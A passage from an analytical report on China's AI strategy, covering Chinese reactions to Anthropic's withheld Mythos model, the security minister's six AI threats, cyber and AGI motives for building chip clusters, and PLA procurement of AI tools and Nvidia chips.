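If the attribution is right, the case is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state value AI for espionage. But it does little to show that they wanted to build a leading model, since they could use an American one.

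### Mythos and the fear of being shut out

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to the American government and about forty organisations, some of which were to use it to find and fix software flaws under a scheme called Project Glasswing. None of the companies Anthropic named as partners was Chinese.

Few Chinese commentators doubted Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. GeekPark, a technology outlet, published an article defending the decision to withhold the model. Its sister publication, Founder Park, argued that the industry had wrongly assumed the best models would always be on sale. It said that if American companies stopped selling them, weaker laboratories could no longer learn from the models' outputs or find out how the models solved problems. The writer joked that Anthropic could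 make money by "collecting protection money" from companies that wanted Mythos to defend them.

Some Chinese scientists preferred cooperation. Later in April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met foreign colleagues in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that groups with limited skills might gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

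That month, at a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese research institute asked Anthropic executives to give Beijing access to Mythos, and they refused. The request did not come from the Chinese government, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine relaying The New York Times, but it alarmed officials at the US National Security Council. The representative may have been gauging the company's response for officials or acting alone, so the request is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted at the time.

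By August there was better evidence. Officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and wondered why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They planned no immediate action against Anthropic, but were preparing sanctions and other responses in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies. Their complaint about access resembles the request in Singapore. This makes it a little more likely that the institute knew what officials wanted, although the officials may have started complaining only after Anthropic refused.

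American policy gave them another reason to worry. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to leading AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that a foreign government can now take it away within days. China lost little, since Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies the year before, but the order made future access seem less likely.

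Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called for China to respond by building its own equivalent of Mythos, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. His company sells protection against hackers, so he had a commercial interest in the alarm.

#### Chen Yixin's six threats

In an article published on 13 September in a magazine managed by the CAC, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the most detailed official account of how AI could harm China. The first of the six threats he listed was to political security. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign domination of the technology, disruption of government and society, and changes in warfare. Chen's ministry has also reportedly helped companies get restricted chips.

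On the first, he wrote that "hostile forces" could cheaply use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. On the second, 聯合新聞網's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*, a Taiwanese news report, says he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI attacks and defends against AI. None of the six was that a machine might escape human control. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* notes that he did not mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for slower development.

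The Singapore law professor Henry Gao interprets the article as a message to Chinese companies and foreign competitors that Beijing would not compromise political security for an international safety agreement. In comments to The New York Times, relayed in 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, he says that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest rather than a shared mission. The article fits this interpretation, though Chen, as a spy chief, would be expected to write about enemies. Xi is a more important source, and he had spoken at the World AI Conference in July about keeping AI under human control. Chen's list of six threats does not include losing that control.

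Chen seems to have used Mythos as a new argument for policies that Beijing already had. He wanted more research on computing chips, development frameworks and application software, and faster construction of data pools and the national computing network, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also called for new laws and a platform for supervising AI security. In Cowhig's translation of the opening of Chen's article, Chen restates the existing policy of self-reliance and an emphasis on applications, with security as the "baseline requirement".

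His third threat gives Beijing another reason to want good Chinese models. Some Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products, and they are more likely to do so if the Chinese alternatives are worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was popular with Chinese programmers even though Claude was officially unavailable in China. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, after a developer found that it contained code for detecting users in China. A government that worried only about leaks would want Chinese models good enough to replace the foreign ones, but it would not need them to be the best in the world.

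### Could cyber goals lead to the same clusters?

According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said that some of Mythos's cyber abilities came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A state that wants such abilities may therefore have to build a model that is good at reasoning and programming in general, even if nobody in its government believes in AGI. Specialised training may also contribute. The name GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that OpenAI adapted a general model for cyber work, though the company still needed a strong general model to start from.

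Kimi K3 is the best Chinese example of a general model with some hacking ability. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed it in July 2026, it scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for the best earlier downloadable model. It did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged twenty. It got through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare the models' abilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

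The earlier rule for when leaders would pool chips, *p* × *V* > *C*, leaves out this benefit. With cyber goals included, they would pool chips if

*p* × *V* + *q* × *S* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the training run produces a model with skills like Mythos's, and *S* is what leaders think those skills are worth. Suppose the run costs 100, AGI is worth 10,000, and leaders give the run half a percent chance of reaching it. The AGI part is then worth 50, which isn't enough. A 60% chance of cyber skills worth 100 adds another 60, and the total of 110 is just enough. If better chips cut the cost to 55, the cyber part would be enough by itself.

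The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how cyber goals can support the chip-access claim as well as compete with it. Better chips could lead Beijing to build a giant cluster for hacking and cyber defence. This would not count as AGI-oriented development, because AGI would not be the goal. But a striking model trained on the cluster might then persuade officials to aim for AGI. American planners who saw the cluster would find it hard to tell whether it was meant for cyber operations or AGI.

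The argument for such a cluster is weaker if Beijing has cheaper ways to meet its cyber goals. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and Chinese state firms have a poor reputation for cybersecurity. Ordinary repairs and backups might protect them better than a Chinese Mythos would. For attacks, a spy agency that could steal or rent a suitable model would not need to train one, and it could use the model without many chips. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a realistic simulated attack at about £65, so 10,000 attempts would cost £650,000.

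Beijing's decisions on chips after April 2026 are the best available test of how much Mythos changed. The government let in only small numbers of H200s and reportedly left most of the chips in Hong Kong. If Mythos had persuaded leaders that they urgently needed a frontier model, they would probably have let in foreign chips quickly. They approved the H200 purchases in July, around the time officials were meeting companies about their most advanced models, so alarm over Mythos may have contributed a little to the approval.

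Cyber goals also explain some of this reluctance, because the same security concern can make leaders want a strong model and distrust the foreign hardware for training it. The January plan to keep the H200 out of sensitive bodies but let private companies buy it would have partly addressed both.

The table compares what cyber goals and an AGI goal would each lead Beijing to do.

| Evidence | Cyber goals | AGI goal | Record in 2026 |
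|---|---|---|---|
| First users of the best model | Security agencies, ministries and critical state firms | Researchers building the next model | Moonshot released Kimi K3 to everyone |
| Response to a Chinese model as good as Mythos | Repair Chinese systems and limit access | Start a larger training run at once | Kimi K3 fell well short in July |
| Chip imports | Enough to build and run a strong model, with security checks | As many as possible, with training first | Small quotas of H200s |
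| Official warnings | Hostile foreigners and political opponents | Falling behind in AGI | Chen's six threats |

The second row would probably be the most informative. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Karson Elmgren works, expected it by February 2027. If the government then treated the matching model as a finished tool for cyber attack and defence, cyber goals would be the better explanation. If it instead gave the laboratory that built the model several times as many chips, an AGI goal would become much more likely, although officials might only be trying to keep up with better American hacking models.

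### Control can mean delay

Fear of powerful models also gives the Party a reason to slow their release. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the NDRC, summarised Xi's message on AI safety as controlling risks and strengthening prevention. Officials have discussed the dangers of increasingly powerful models with Alibaba and other companies. In the summer, Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed tiered access, with a model's abilities and risks determining who could use it.

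The most far-reaching proposals would restrict foreigners. In June and early July, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reports that officials also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They had not decided on any of these measures at the time. October's proposal to license exports might cover models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot has already published K3, and requiring a licence now would not reverse that.

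Such limits would be expensive for Chinese companies, which won users worldwide with cheap models that anyone could download. In The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expects that Beijing will have to accept, as Washington has, that some models will eventually become dangerous.

Three of the four ChinaTalk staff who estimated the odds in July thought the most likely outcome, or joint most likely, was that the state would give trusted bodies early access and release the model later. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave a 45% chance that only laboratories and ministries would use the model. She argued that a model is easier to hide than the mines and factories of the Party's earlier secret projects.

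Releasing a model later does not necessarily slow development. Before the release, the company can train its next model while security agencies use the current one, which the armed forces' cyber units would want too. But the company earns less in the meantime, which would hurt laboratories that depend on sales more than one with patient investors, such as DeepSeek. Officials also have a reason to delay, because one who approves a dangerous model has more to lose than one who asks for another test.

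Some security experts want more checks on AI because they expect checks to help it spread. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity conference in January that the AI contest was a marathon and that wide adoption would decide it, rather than any one breakthrough. He argued that banks, power companies and government offices won't dare to use AI widely until they know how much damage its mistakes could do and who would be responsible (马 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*).

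The wide use of AI in China is also hard to explain by fear alone. According to *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), the Chinese financial site JRJ's summary of Chen's article, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and the country was processing over 140 trillion tokens a day. Chen presents these figures as evidence of exposure to hostile propaganda. But the government has been promoting this growth and has set a target of 90% adoption, so its leaders must think the economic gains are worth considerable political risk.

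Security goals explain China's limits on AI better than its spending on it. They account for the tests on political content, the suspicion of foreign products and the proposed controls on exporting models. They may also explain why the national AI fund wanted voting rights in DeepSeek. Voting rights give a shareholder, whether or not it believes in AGI, a better chance of learning early about a dangerous model and influencing its release.

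## How much do military goals explain?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI for more than hacking. The military explanation for China's AI strategy is that the leadership expects AI to decide future wars, above all one over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The PLA plans for the possibility that the United States would fight on Taiwan's side. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), describes a Taiwan war involving the United States as the most demanding war the PLA prepares for.

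The Party has set goals for the PLA for 2027, 2035 and 2049. By 2027 the PLA should speed up the combined development of "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", and by 2049 it should be a world-class force. Beijing has not published what the 2027 goal requires. Chinese media have linked it to the ability to counter American forces in the region and push Taiwan's leaders into negotiating on Beijing's terms.

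A general preparing for a possible war over Taiwan in 2027 needs AI that already works or soon will. That is a good reason to put existing AI into the armed forces quickly, but AGI might arrive too late to justify gambling on it. Leaders who expected decades of rivalry could reasonably see more military value in AGI.

### Intelligentized warfare

Mechanization gave armies tanks and aircraft, and informatization connected them through networks. Intelligentization adds AI to help find targets, make decisions and control weapons. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that the 2026 Five-Year Plan makes intelligentization a military priority and emphasizes AI, unmanned systems and the information networks that connect them.

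The PLA's main operational concept is "multi-domain precision warfare", in which it would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American system of sensors, communications and command posts, then strike them with whichever forces are best placed. The analysis has to be fast because targets move. An aircraft carrier at 30 knots travels about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so a satellite image that takes an analyst that long to check may no longer be much use to a missile crew.

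*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows what the PLA wants in practice. For sensing, the PLA has asked for software to detect ships and submarines and to combine reports from different sensors. China had more than 359 surveillance and reconnaissance satellites by January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, so it probably has more images than its analysts can examine.

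For command, the PLA wants systems that predict political crises from news and social media, suggest plans and help choose targets. Many armed forces are buying such tools, but the PLA has a particular reason to want them. It has not fought a war in decades, and it hopes AI can make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

The PLA also wants AI to coordinate drones. In one request, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. There is less published evidence on logistics, though the Pentagon says the war in Ukraine has reinforced the PLA's efforts to improve its supply system. AI could help by predicting which units will run short of fuel or parts.

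Products on display have lagged behind these ambitions. The Pentagon found that the AI features advertised at China's main air show in 2024 were either promises about the future or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets or fly them remotely. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics. These experts saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military, but many worried that the PLA was behind in developing and using it.

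### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentized warfare, so the PLA seeks help from civilian companies and universities under a policy called military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present version in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy. Beijing now uses the term less often in public, but its goals for the defence industry have not changed.

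The government has made it easier for civilian companies to bid for defence contracts. It also offers subsidies and tax breaks to companies that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Registered military suppliers can also win contracts closed to public bidding, often at better margins than from civilian customers.

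Language models are an obvious technology for China's military to borrow from companies. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the Pentagon on three uses: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda to its audience. Companies developed these capabilities for ordinary customers, and the military can use them with fairly small changes.

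### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants, but they leave out classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 awards that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The "AI-related" category includes virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so some of the money probably went to fairly ordinary equipment.

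State-owned defence groups, led by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, were still the largest suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. A Chengdu drone maker sold the PLA a complete combat system, and a leading Beijing university worked on targeting and coordination for groups of drones, according to South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says*. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the new suppliers came because of military-civil fusion or would have come anyway.

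Probasco and colleagues studied over 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The army seems to be trying many things cheaply to see what works. A request shows only that a unit wanted something, not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked.

Counts like these depend heavily on the search method. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells Chinese procurement data, searched more than 850,000 records going back to 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and found only 1,617 tenders.

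#### DeepSeek in uniform

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, all from a six-month period in 2025. According to Taiwan News (2025), Reuters reported about a dozen such tenders that year, for projects including packs of robot dogs and drone swarms that track targets by themselves. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen.

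Most of the known requests are more mundane. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Other requests involved psychological warfare and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. These requests don't show that DeepSeek itself worked on the projects, because anyone, including a defence contractor, can download its models and build a product around them.

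#### Nvidia chips under other labels

The records also contain many requests for American chips. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study by WireScreen, a corporate intelligence company, of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them named particular chips. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The buyers included cyber, air and rocket forces, and some asked for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers, which made the purchases look domestic.

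WireScreen describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, while The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* says it "sought" them. "Sought" is safer, since some tenders failed and suppliers ran short. Some of the A100 records may also date from before Washington banned the chip in October 2022. Bresnick thinks independent distributors probably supply the chips, and he sees no sign that American companies sell them to the PLA.

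The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on an American trade blacklist since 2015. Digital China, a Chinese distributor, won the contract for 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. If each node had eight H100s, the cluster would have 3,792 of them, less than 4% as many as xAI's cluster in Memphis. The real number is probably lower, because $116,000 a node is much less than an eight-H100 server normally costs.

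### How much compute do military uses need?

The PLA's uses for AI differ enormously in the computing power they need, and only some would gain much from frontier foreign chips.

| Use | Hardware | Gain from frontier foreign chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on a drone | A small, low-power chip in the drone | Almost none |
| Running a language model for planning or intelligence | A few data-centre chips per copy | Faster answers and more users |
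| Adapting an existing language model to military data | Tens of chips for a day or more | Less waiting, fewer software problems |
| Simulating weapons | A supercomputer, often with high-precision arithmetic | Depends on the chip and the method |
| Training a leading general model | Tens of thousands of linked chips or more | Very large |

A small model that recognises vehicles might need 10 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is 300 billion operations a second, about 1/2,500 of what a Huawei 910C can do. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, which is too much for a small drone. Bresnick, who favours tighter export controls, accepts that many computer-vision uses don't need advanced chips.

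Language models need more memory and bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the chips must read all of it to generate each token. Two 910Cs have enough memory to hold the model. Their combined bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes a second would let them produce at most 46 tokens a second for one user, compared with 69 for two H200s. At those speeds, an intelligence officer would wait about eleven seconds for a 500-token answer from Huawei's chips and seven from Nvidia's. The difference would matter more if thousands of officers used the system at once, but the PLA could buy more chips.

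Adapting a model to military work is also feasible with few chips. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, describes a patent application from a state-owned defence institute for training a military language model on satellite images, intercepted signals, reports from human sources and other intelligence. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would finish in about 18 hours. If 910Cs performed 60% as well, as in DeepSeek's tests, sixteen of them would take about 31 hours.

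A PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s in May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick. It wanted to use language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which could help predict how a target appears on a radar or heat sensor.

Conventional weapons simulations, such as modeling airflow around a missile, often need 64-bit arithmetic to stop small errors from building up. Nvidia's newer AI chips can be worse at this than older ones. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 can do about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and the newer B300 little more than one trillion. The PLA can also use supercomputers built on ordinary processors. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time, equivalent to 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips.

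Training a leading general model is the only task that clearly requires very large numbers of frontier chips. The PLA would want such a model for advanced hacking and possibly for complicated planning, but so far it has mostly adopted models from civilian laboratories.

### Do chip sales make the PLA stronger?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that selling chips to China helps the PLA because military units can get the chips and Chinese companies can use them to train models that the PLA later adopts. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025), a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, goes further and treats any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for its military.

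Nvidia's Jensen Huang replies that the PLA doesn't need his company's chips and couldn't rely on them because of security concerns, but the procurement requests show that some units want them anyway. Nvidia's argument about quantity is better. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in the military records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. He had earlier said that small quantities of old, second-hand chips don't enable anything new, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025).

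Visible military demand for AI chips is small. If each of WireScreen's 540 records had led to the delivery of 100 H100s, which is probably far too many, the total over seven years would be 54,000. About 90,000 Huawei 910Cs could do the same work, which is less than half the lowest estimate of Huawei's output for 2025. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation says that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm this, but it did find PLA affiliates asking for and using Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

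But most PLA projects don't need the 100,000-chip systems that Rizzo uses for comparison. Sixteen H100s are too few to train a leading model but enough for useful weapons research. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers to run a password-cracking program, which doesn't require a giant cluster either. Replacing Nvidia's chips also takes time and money. WireScreen found that export controls had raised costs at every stage and pushed buyers toward shell companies and rented computing power.

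Chips probably help the PLA more in the second way, through civilian models. Without Nvidia's chips, Chinese laboratories would have built weaker models, and the PLA would have had to borrow those. The PLA would have lost less than this suggests, though, because it very likely uses American models too, including Meta's, according to Recorded Future. The "DeepSeek-70B" that the PLA laboratory wanted was probably DeepSeek's adaptation of Meta's Llama, which anyone could download. Withholding chips would deprive the PLA most where American companies keep their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

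Chip sales therefore affect the PLA's power mainly through the quality of China's best civilian models. This is a serious argument for export controls, but it doesn't show that Beijing wants the chips for military reasons. A government can benefit from a military use that had little influence on its decision.

### Does the PLA shape national AI policy?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the Party treats advanced AI from China's civilian developers as essential to military modernization (CNAS 2026). Xi has also told the PLA to intelligentize faster. But the leadership could want the armed forces to use civilian AI without building the national AI programme for them.

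Judging by published contracts, the military appears to be a minor customer for AI. Its published AI contracts came to about $270 million a year, roughly 0.1% of China's announced 2024 defence budget of $231 billion. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are together spending about 500 times as much on data centres and chips. Actual military spending must be higher, because some contracts are classified. Low spending could also mean that military-civil fusion is working, since companies would then pay to develop the models and the PLA would get them cheaply.

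Cases where military and civilian interests conflict are more informative. For years, Beijing has let Chinese companies give away their best models, which American and Taiwanese forces can download too. A government that cared most about military advantage would probably not allow this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes the policy to its commercial benefits, since wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 adapted versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. The export licences Beijing proposed in October may be a sign that security now matters more to Beijing.

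Equipping the PLA doesn't seem to have been Beijing's reason for considering H200 chip imports. The January 2026 import plan would have excluded the armed forces, although the PLA could still have used models trained on those chips.

Military goals explain self-reliance better than they explain any other part of China's AI policy. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a government preparing for a war there would have to assume it would lose its supply almost immediately, whatever Washington had promised. The Pentagon reports that after watching the Western response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, PLA writers expect future wars to involve blockades and comprehensive sanctions. The risk of losing supply gives Beijing a reason to keep supporting Huawei even if the United States lifted every export control. It also makes a stockpile of foreign chips in mainland China useful, so military goals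 explain less well why so many of them have been left in Hong Kong.

The PLA's published goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049 don't mention AGI. The closest requests are for systems that combine several large models to handle text, speech, images and code, which would be "general-purpose" only in the modest sense. Projects with six-month deadlines are not attempts to build AGI. The journal articles that CSET studied are less useful here because they were published before ChatGPT changed what most people expected from AI, and military thinkers may have become more ambitious since.

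The PLA could have a classified AGI project, but its largest known cluster would be far too small for one. Its leadership has also been in turmoil. In October 2023 Xi's government removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, probably for corruption in his previous job running the department that buys the PLA's weapons. Investigations of other senior commanders followed. This would have given Xi some reason to leave the most ambitious AI research with civilian laboratories.
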